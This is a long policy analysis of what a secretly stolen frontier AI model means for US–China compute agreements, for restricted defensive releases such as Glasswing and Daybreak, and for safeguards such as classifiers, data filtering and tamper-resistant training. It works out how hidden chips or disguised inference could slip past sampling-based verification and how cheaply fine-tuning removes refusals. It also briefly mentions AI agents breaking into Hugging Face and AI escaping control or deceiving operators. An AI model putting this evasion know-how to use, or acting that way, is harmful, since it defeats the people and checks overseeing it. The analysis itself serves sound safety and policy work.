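A cheat without a stolen model has to hide enough chips, train a model on them, and then use the model to gain an advantage. Suppose it has hidden 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half the rated speed. Together they do about 6.5 × 10^23 operations a day, so a training run of 10^27 operations, a round figure for a frontier model, would take a little over four years. If the cheat needs another year to turn the model into an advantage, its breakout time is just over five years. With a stolen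 model it skips the training, and its breakout time is one year.

Suppose one side would take six months to find a cheat's hidden chips and ten more to respond. It would have years to spare if the cheat had to train its own model, but would be four months too late if the cheat already had the other side's model and could break out in a year. These figures are invented, but any small hidden project would save a lot of time if it didn't have to train a model. The designers of an agreement should calculate breakout time as if the cheat already had the best model in existence.

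### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends, rather than predicts, an agreement between the United States and China called Plan A. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the two governments delay it until 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan who is not a listed co-author, explains how the agreement would work.

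The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips. The few companies that design or make the chips are in the two countries or in states that depend on them, so the governments could order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and could send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. The chips would then move to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side could audit. The tools for monitoring what happens inside would take one to two years to get ready.

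Training would stop at first, but from the early 2030s companies would train stronger models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate, and people everywhere could use these models. A stolen model would gradually become less valuable, because everyone would have access to something better once the ceiling rose above its level. Until then, the danger is what the thief does with the copy on unmonitored chips.

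### The missing 1.5 percent

If the agreement covers one million chips, inspectors would account for 985,000, and 15,000 could be missing. A model with a trillion one-byte weights needs the memory of about 13 H100s, so a set of 16 could run it. The 15,000 chips would make 937 sets, and if each worked on 20 tasks at once, the thief would have almost 19,000 copies at work, enough to search a great deal of software for weaknesses. The thief could also spread the sets over many buildings, because separate copies don't need the fast connections that training does. A single site with all 15,000 chips would draw about 20 megawatts and be easier to find.

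The hidden chips are much less useful for research. The monitored side would have 66 times as many, so if research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in one of the earlier examples, the hidden project would advance at about an eighth of the speed that the monitored chips would allow without a ceiling. That is about a month and a half of full-speed progress each year.

At that rate, though, if the leader's model is six months ahead of the thief's own, stealing it saves the hidden project about four years of work. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If that estimate assumes no theft, a stolen model could cut ten years to about six. But research speed might depend less on compute than this assumes. If it grows with the fourth root of compute, the project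 makes about four months of progress a year, and the theft saves it about a year and a half.

The number of hidden chips also matters more than their share of the total. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029. Of those, 1.5 percent is 3 million, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The group estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's compute with a year's preparation, so 1.5 percent is slightly above the pessimistic end of its range. Its story about a covert Chinese project assumes about 500,000 chips, which is still 33 times as many hidden chips as in the one-million example.

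### Sharing research while guarding the weights

Plan A would also make AI research public under a rule called total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, describes the rule in detail. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or a model's design. Anyone could also run the experiments that a company's own researchers can run. The weights would stay secured, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

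Under this rule, stealing methods would be pointless. A company whose algorithmic secrets had been stolen without its knowledge would lose nothing more by publishing them, and the thief would no longer be ahead of anyone else. The leader also wouldn't have to guess whether its secrets had leaked.

But shared research makes stolen weights more useful. Under Plan A, a thief that took only the weights could read the methods it needed to build a successor. The AI Futures Project proposes to limit this by getting most progress from bigger training runs instead of better methods, since a hidden project can copy published methods but not chips. It also advises against publishing frontier weights, which hidden projects could use. In its default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top human experts, so a model stolen at the expert-beating stage would be far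 more dangerous than one stolen today.

The rule would therefore work best if the agreement began before models could do most AI research by themselves, and if the weights of later models were well protected. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres whose outside connections are so slow that sending out the weights would take decades, and guards who search people for USB drives. These measures could prevent future thefts but would not affect copies made before the agreement.

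### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns advanced AI could cause human extinction, want a stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely.

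The draft limits training by counting FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. It bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs need neither. The ban would cover retraining some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Verification starts with finding the chips, through supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power use, spies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips so they could check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones.

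The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same assurance. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make it easier to monitor through interviews and whistleblowers.

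The draft leaves a gap if one side has secretly stolen a model. Sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster the draft permits, would need about four years at half speed to perform 10^24 operations, but they have enough memory to run a stolen trillion-weight model immediately. Scher and colleagues accept that if a dangerous model already exists, an agreement must control the use of models as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. Their framework focuses on preventing such a model from being trained, which is a good reason to start early.

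The paper acknowledges substantial drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. Breakout time would also be shorter than if countries dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, in which case a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. A stolen model would not shorten that wait, since the thief would have no chips to run it on.

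### Catching a stolen model on monitored chips

An agreement can limit a thief to running a stolen model on hidden chips if inspectors can tell which model is running in a monitored data centre. Most proposals for doing this rely on sampling. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes devices that record traffic into and out of groups of chips. The operator commits to these records in advance so that it can't change them later. Inspectors then rerun a random sample of the recorded work on isolated machines to see whether an approved model gives the same output. The design can check whether chips are training or running models, and whether they run only approved models.

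Sampling works because a thief has to disguise many answers to get much use from the stolen model. Suppose inspectors check one answer in every million. A thief that disguises *k* answers goes unnoticed with probability (1 − 10^−6)^*k*, which is 37 percent for one million answers and less than 1 percent for five million. However, a few thousand disguised answers would almost certainly go unnoticed, and those might be enough to plan one attack.

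Checking only that chips are not training new models would not detect a rival running a stolen one. Plan A proposes removing the fast network that connects racks of chips during training. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a trillion-weight model would take more than a day. This would slow ordinary training enormously, but a model's answers take little data to send, so a stolen model could run almost as well as before. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that develops verification tools, gives the claim that compute is "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of what these tools could prove (inference means running a finished model). To detect a stolen model, that proof would need to be combined with a list of approved models.

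The forum post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes the related argument that coarse checks on aggregate figures, such as the compute used to train a model or the split between training and inference, reveal too little to rule out covert development or use. Finer checks could do so, but most are still designs or early tests. In one test, wiping the memory of a rack of chips took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough to hold a hundred copies of a trillion-weight model.

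### Deterrence by sabotage

The Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) proposal relies on threats. Its proponents argue that once states understand what powerful AI could do to their security, each will sabotage any rival project that threatens it. If every state expects this, they argue, none will try to dominate the others by racing ahead.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, works only if each state can see what the other is building. The leader's largest training runs are hard to hide, but a thief can improve a stolen model on far fewer chips, perhaps in several ordinary-looking buildings. A hidden theft would therefore leave only the leader open to sabotage. The thief might also have less reason to sabotage the leader's next model if it expects to steal that model once it is finished.

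A successful attack would destroy chips and buildings, but the thief could keep copies of the weights elsewhere. Losing the chips would still slow the thief down, so sabotage would have some value after a theft if the victim could find the right buildings. Verification would help each side find targets, because it records where the other's chips are.

Under Plan A, China's new data centres would be in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each side would be expected to destroy its own chips rather than lose them, so neither could use the monitored chips to restart the race. But if one side had kept 15,000 hidden chips and a stolen model, those chips would go from 1.5 percent of the compute to nearly all of it. The destruction clause is therefore safest when inspectors are most confident that nothing is hidden.

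### Objections

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, argues that Plan A has no real procedure for deciding what to ban. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a new kind of training data. American regulators need months to work out that it may make models more deceptive, and by then companies elsewhere have copied it. The commenter doubts that governments could slow progress in methods more than twofold this way, and would rather dismantle the supply of chips. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replied that dismantling the supply might be as good as Plan A or better, but a hidden project with 100,000 chips would then matter far more, because nobody else would have advanced AI. A stolen model would strengthen his point. A fixed limit on compute still has an advantage after a theft,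 because inspectors can enforce it without first agreeing which ideas are dangerous.

The leader may also refuse to sign. Planned Obsolescence concedes that research transparency would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and a large part of America's lead over China. A leader unsure whether its model is secure should value that lead less. If it sees a 30 percent chance that a rival already has its model, a six-month lead in models shrinks to about four months in expectation. The leader would still have more compute, but Plan A would restrict that too. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits as political support grows.

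A thief could also sign in bad faith. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10 percent chance of success and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. A commenter on its blog objects that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China would gain from signing and cheating even if its hidden project failed. The best answer to this objection after a theft is to slow both sides equally, with the same checks on both. A thief that already had the leader's model would still have far less compute, and without an agreement the leader could use its advantage to pull away again. That gives the thief a reason to sign and comply with most of the terms, but also to keep the stolen copy in reserve.

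Some progress may need so little compute that inspectors miss it. Commenters on Plan A worry that researchers will publish a much more efficient training method, after which limits on large data centres would achieve little. Others reply that most improvements in methods have needed a lot of compute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the largest successful training run spread over scattered computers has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. This eases the worry about training from scratch, but a thief starts with a finished model and can improve it with much smaller runs. MIRI's research ban deals with this more directly than Plan A does, because it would leave fewer published methods to apply to the stolen copy. It would also restrict what scientists may say to each other, which Kokotajlo fears would make it harder for the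 public to judge the risks.

Inspections could help a thief. Devices that record a data centre's traffic handle customers' questions, and may also handle the model's weights when inspectors re-run the work. MIRI's design keeps that evidence on isolated machines. If isolation limits leaks to 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-byte model would take about 250 years to leak, but a 100-kilobyte document of training methods would take 13 minutes. Isolation could therefore protect the weights well and still let the methods leak. That leak would do little damage if the agreement had already made the methods public, but MIRI's draft does not, so it needs stricter limits on what inspectors can see.

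## Which defences help whoever holds the model?

An agreement restrains only the parties that sign it and keep to it. Defences make targets harder to harm, so they work whether or not the thief cooperates. But some defences work only while attackers lack the model. If the model were secretly stolen, those defences would stop working without the defenders knowing.

### Two kinds of defence

Some defences, such as giving the makers of a web browser early access to a new model, depend on a head start, while others work whatever model the attacker uses.

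| Defence that needs no head start | How it works | What a thief with the model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Patched software | The maker removes a flaw and users install the new version | Look for flaws that nobody has found yet |
| Memory-safe languages | The programming language stops a program from touching memory outside its own area | Use other mistakes, such as a faulty login check |
| Formally verified code | A mathematical proof shows that the code does what a written specification requires | Attack something the specification leaves out |
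| Screening of DNA orders | Companies that make DNA compare each order with known dangerous sequences | Look for a company that does not screen |
| Disease surveillance | Laboratories test patients and waste water for unusual infections | Do harm before the alarm |
| Stocks of protective equipment | Hospitals and essential workers have masks and filters ready | Strike where the stocks are thin |

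Defenders can use a head start to produce patches, which keep working after the head start ends. A developer can support anything in the table without first estimating *p*, the probability of a secret theft.

### The patching calculation

Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader, and defenders need two months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. If the defenders get the model as soon as it is ready, they finish two months before the rival can look for the same flaws. But if the rival stole the model on the first day, the defenders are exposed for two months.

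More generally, let *D* be the number of months from the day the model is ready until defenders get it, *L* the number of months from that day until the rival has an equal model, and *P* the number of months defenders need for repairs. The defenders are exposed for *D* + *P* − *L* months. A negative result means they finish repairs before the rival has an equal model. The table assumes that repairs take two months.

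| When the rival has an equal model | Defenders get the model at once | Defenders get it after two months |
|---|---|---|
| After four months | Finish two months early | Finish just in time |
| After one month | Exposed for one month | Exposed for three months |
| On the first day | Exposed for two months | Exposed for four months |

A secret theft changes *L*, which the developer can't observe. But the developer can shorten *D* by giving defenders the model sooner, and can help them shorten *P*. Each month saved reduces exposure by a month if the model has been stolen, and adds a month of margin if the lead is real.

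Defenders also reduce danger faster by fixing the most dangerous flaws first. If a tenth of the flaws carry half the danger, and fixing all of them at a steady pace takes 60 days, starting with that tenth removes half the danger in six days. Fixed flaws stay fixed whoever has the model, but new code brings new flaws, and a stronger model will find old ones that its predecessor missed.

### Project Glasswing

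Two developers ran restricted-release programmes in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The partners received Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme had about 50 partners by late May. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic, 2026).

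Anthropic reported in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) archives the company's public count of reports and patches from 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November.

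| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another flaw. Some reports are false alarms or concern minor flaws, and Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. But a patch protects only the users who install it.

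Human labour is the bottleneck in getting flaws fixed. Outside security firms reproduce most of the serious findings before reporting them, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic put the average repair time for a serious flaw at two weeks, but that probably covers only flaws that had already been fixed, since in May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones reported to them.

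Outsiders have questioned the figures. In the blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found something "fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. The security company VulnCheck compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted only 217 fixes in the ledger in November, against 629 on the dashboard. The ledger figure is probably too low, because VulnCheck traced 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic and notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only occasionally.

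VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner that leaves maintainers to check its findings. They confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine.

Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Repairing flaws in time would also keep this number low, and a state using a stolen model would try not to get caught, so the number may not support VulnCheck's view that Anthropic exaggerated the danger.

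### Daybreak

OpenAI launched Daybreak on 11 May. Any organisation could ask for a scan of its software, and verified defenders could apply for models with fewer restrictions. In August, the company split this access into two tiers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for hacking, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95 percent of advanced requests in OpenAI's own test, compared with 2 percent under Blue. OpenAI checks applicants' identities and monitors how they use the models. In September, it began requiring hardware security keys for individual accounts.

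OpenAI reports far more repairs than Anthropic. *Daybreak* (OpenAI, June 2026) says that the company's Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March. Human reviewers had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks had counted over 500,000. OpenAI gives no breakdown by severity, so the totals may include many trivial flaws.

The difference probably depends more on who makes the repairs than on the model. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7. They were fixing their own code, so they didn't need a volunteer to accept the change. OpenAI is trying to give volunteers similar help through Patch the Planet, in which paid experts check findings and prepare fixes before maintainers see them. Its first five-day sprint led to dozens of merged patches. But the programme still had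 open flaws in August, when OpenAI was working to disclose and repair over 400 that its new model had found in the core of a popular operating system.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic's head start over other American companies lasted weeks. According to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on expert hacking tasks in AISI tests and Mythos Preview averaged 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 finished the simulated 32-step break-in twice in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview finished it three times. These results came five weeks after Glasswing began.

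AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. If that held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched it between early August and early November 2026. By the end of that period, maintainers had patched about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic reported. So even without theft, the head start was probably too short for much of this software.

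The lag also depends on the target. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, published on 23 July. One task was to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in to a weakly defended company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. A browser maker therefore still had a real head start, while a poorly protected company had almost none.

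A government order can also cut defenders off from a model, but it would have no effect on a stolen copy. In a letter on 12 June, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model, and international access to the other returned on 1 July.

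Safeguards can cause a smaller version of the same problem. In ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*, Alex Goller, a solution architect at the security company Illumio, said that the staff responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models. Daybreak Blue is meant to prevent that.

### Adaptation buffers

The case for programmes like these rests partly on the adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, set out the idea in the essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a new capability pays a great deal for it, but the cost then falls quickly, and many others can soon afford it. Toner argues that stopping this spread for good would require very intrusive controls,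 and that society should instead use the buffer to prepare.

If one state secretly takes a model, criminals and lone attackers still lack it, and the state has a reason not to share its copy, whose value depends on secrecy. Defenders who use the buffer to protect banks from fraud or hospitals from extortion therefore lose little, but those protecting a government from that state's spying lose the whole buffer at once.

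If the thief sold or published the weights, the buffer would end for everyone. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a European think tank's report on open-weight models, stresses that nobody can recall weights after their release, and therefore recommends investing in society's ability to cope with misuse. That advice suits theft even better, because defenders would know the date of an open release but might not know when a theft happened.

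### Defensive acceleration

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, does not need a buffer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He argues that people should speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as secure software, better indoor air and faster vaccines. He thinks people have less reason to submit to a powerful protector when defence is easy, which also weakens the case for plans in which one careful group gets far ahead and keeps everyone else safe.

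That reasoning suits a leader that may have lost its lead, because it assumes that attackers will have powerful technology. But the approach is slower than a restricted release. Replacing old software or improving ventilation in public buildings takes years, and a secret theft may already have happened. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that defence might not be enough if very powerful AI came soon. He suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Such a limit would give more time without depending on a lead, but it needs the kind of verification discussed earlier.

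The Institute for Progress reaches similar recommendations from a more cautious starting point. In the guest post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues ask that any policy be cheap, or clearly useful, even if AI never automates its own research. One of their seven areas is technologies that help society withstand disruption. If the danger became severe, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research into safety and wider use of existing AI. The same standard works for theft, because secure hospital software and early warning of epidemics would be worth having even if no rival ever stole a model.

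### Can more compute replace a lost head start?

The leader can make up for part of a lost head start by using its larger compute to search for flaws much faster than the thief. Suppose defenders can use 16 times as much compute as the thief and both search the same software at random. The defenders then have a 16 in 17 chance, about 94 percent, of finding any given flaw first. But the thief needs only one flaw that they missed. If the thief finds ten usable flaws, the chance that defenders had already found all of them is about 55 percent, and for 50 flaws it is about 5 percent.

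Defenders also need to repair a flaw before the thief finds it. If they find it a week before the thief but take a month to repair it, the thief has three weeks to use it. Glasswing's figures suggest that more searching would mostly lengthen the queue of flaws awaiting review, since Anthropic says human review limits its pace. The leader could instead use the compute to check reports and to write and test patches, as many Glasswing partners already do.

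Compute may be most useful for removing whole types of flaw, because nobody then has to find each one. About two-thirds of the numbered flaws whose details Anthropic had published by November were memory errors, such as a program writing past the end of the space set aside for it. Rewriting the software in a memory-safe language would prevent most of these or turn them into harmless crashes. The rest, which include forged security certificates and bypassed logins, would need other fixes.

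Formal verification could also let defenders use compute to improve security with less human checking, because a computer can confirm that a proof is correct. People still have to write the specification, and a proof of the wrong property doesn't make the program safe. Both approaches take a long time to apply to large old systems, so they protect better against a thief who gets the model next year than against one who already has it.

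### When defensive work helps the attacker

Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixed, then attack users who haven't installed the update. The security researcher Himanshu Anand, quoted in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), claims that AI can do this in 30 minutes. That is one researcher's figure, but even a few days would be faster than most organisations install updates.

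Anand also describes ten unrelated researchers finding the same flaw within six weeks. The usual rule gives a maintainer 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, on the assumption that attackers probably don't know about it. A rival with the same model could find the flaw on the same day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to cut the period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. A shorter deadline makes sense if model theft is likely, but it could expose users of projects whose volunteers can't keep up.

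The list of unrepaired flaws is also worth stealing. By November outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, and the company had reported 1,862 of those they reviewed. Some of the other 4,000 or so may be duplicates, but an intruder who copied the list could attack without running a model. Until a finding's disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic hash of it, so outsiders can check the record later without learning about the flaw now. Anthropic should protect the full list as carefully as the model weights.

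### Where attack stays cheaper than defence

Software defenders have an advantage because a maker can copy a patch to a billion devices at almost no cost. Physical defence requires buying a mask for each nurse and a filter for each building, while a person who releases a dangerous disease needs to succeed only once. If the model makes such an attack much easier, a country could spend heavily on defence and still be less safe than before. Screening and surveillance help most here because they work before the disease has spread widely.

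Woodward and Rogoyski cite Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of science and technology studies, who argues that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace depends on how much each organisation can spend. They conclude that well-funded defenders may gain from AI while organisations with old systems and little money fall further behind. Hospitals and utilities are often in the second group. A hospital may be unable to switch off a scanner to update it, or may need the manufacturer's approval first.

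For these organisations, the patching calculation must include the time it takes to install a fix. If repairs take two months and a hospital takes another six to install them, a real four-month lead leaves the hospital exposed for four months. A theft on the first day raises this to eight. A restricted release can't close that gap unless the help reaches the hospital as well as the maker of its software.

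Simple precautions help slow organisations more than early access to a model does. Anthropic recommends requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default settings and keeping full logs, because these measures don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. Hospitals can also keep offline copies of their records and practise working without computers. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly used familiar openings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. In one, a 2025 espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, a Chinese state-sponsored group had Anthropic's coding agent do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. A stronger stolen model could find openings that ordinary precautions miss.

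### Harms that patching does not reach

Better defences would make it somewhat harder for an AI system to escape its developer's control. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents obtained login credentials and used a previously unknown flaw, so more secure software and tighter control of credentials might have stopped or slowed them. These defences would not stop a system from deceiving the people who run it or persuading someone to give it access. They also would not make a thief test a stolen model before using it to build a more powerful one.

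These defences also do not prevent a government from using a stolen model against its own citizens, because it controls the networks and the police. They reduce the damage a thief can do to other people's computers and health, and some of the damage from a system that nobody controls. A developer whose main fear is losing control of AI therefore still needs safeguards that act on the model, or limits on how quickly anyone builds the next one.

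## Which safeguards still work on a stolen copy?

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the controls on the developer's servers and can undo some of the safety training. No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, so the best evidence comes from open-weight models, whose users also hold the weights.

### What the thief leaves behind

While a developer hosts a model, it can watch how people use it, investigate abuse and switch the model off. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that it loses these powers over any copy that someone else holds. After a theft, four protections stop working:

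- Usage monitoring fails because the thief's questions never reach the developer.
- Classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers, run beside the model, so the thief simply doesn't install them.
- Account checks, such as the identity checks for Daybreak, don't affect someone who never opens an account.
- The developer can't correct or withdraw the copy if it later finds a fault.

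The last of these has already mattered for a hosted model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading that model over three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall the copies.

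A stolen closed model could be more dangerous than a published one of the same ability. A developer that keeps its weights private can rely on classifiers and monitoring instead of building safeguards into the weights, as it would have to if it planned to publish them. The developer may also have a version from before safety training, or one it trained for hacking, like GPT-5.6-Cyber. A thief that took either version would have few safeguards to remove.

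The developer's safety tests are also weak evidence of how the stolen copy will behave, because the thief can modify it. Toh and Jain note that test results for one model don't carry over to modified versions of it. A developer that wants to know how much harm a theft could do should therefore remove the safeguards from its own model and test the result.

### Why refusals come off easily

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The developer then fine-tunes it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it refuses dangerous requests. This further training changes when the model uses its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, cites the argument that safety fine-tuning is often only a "wrapper" around abilities that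 remain. Anyone with the weights can remove the wrapper by fine-tuning the model again.

In early experiments, removing a model's safety training cost very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes one in which researchers broke a model's safety training with ten examples and less than $0.20 of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. In another, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200. These were older models, but AISI found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were still enough.

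The most thorough recent test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covers 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one model with added defences. It attacked each model in nine ways, with 40 settings for each attack, and scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is not much use to an attacker. For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74.

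All 21 models had about 8 billion weights or fewer, while a frontier model may have a trillion. But the wrapper explanation gives no reason to expect bigger models to keep refusing after fine-tuning, and a thief able to run a frontier model can afford a short fine-tuning run.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can remove dangerous text from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns what a thief wants from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights. The simplest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, which removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about such threats and about as well on other tests.

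The team then tried to teach the missing subject back to the filtered models. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. Safeguards added after pretraining failed at least ten times sooner.

This attack was small by a state's standards, taking 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. A thief with 1,000 such chips for 30 days would have 720,000 chip-hours, about 21,000 times as many. If a step on a trillion-weight model takes 145 times as much compute, in proportion to its size, the thief could still run almost 150 times as many steps as the researchers did. DeepSeek has 20,000 chips in total, according to the leaked transcript, so 1,000 is a modest assumption. The thief could also use more text. If the filtered documents were of average length, the filter removed about 40 billion tokens, and the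 attack put back less than 1 percent of that.

Removing individual tokens from the training data works better than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on data without medical text, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is a good sign for frontier models.

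The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, though. A thief would not have to spend 7,000 times as much to teach it the subject, because the stolen model already reads and reasons well and needs training only on what is missing. Rathi and Radford also tested hostile fine-tuning and found filtering ten times as robust to it as a leading method of making a finished model forget. Such methods often fail after a few steps of fine-tuning, so a tenfold improvement may not be much of an obstacle to a state.

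The thief may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a model trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer, the model used it. A state could likewise give the stolen model documents it has collected.

Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that filtering training data works best on whole fields of science and poorly on narrow topics or on attitudes such as rudeness. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss had little effect, possibly because of how the developers did it. Hacking knowledge is even harder to filter out, since the same knowledge lets a model both attack and repair software. No developer would filter out the ability to program or do research, which a rival government would probably want most.

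After a theft, filtering may therefore help mainly against whoever gets the model next. If the thief sells its copy or loses it to criminals, the new holders would probably lack both the chips and the expertise to teach it the missing biology. The developer has to filter the data before pretraining, so filtering can't protect a model that a thief may already have.

### Training that resists tampering

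A developer can also try to make the finished weights hard to retrain. In one approach, the developer simulates, during training, a thief's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until the attack stops working. In another, called circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that its internal activity is scrambled whenever it handles a dangerous subject.

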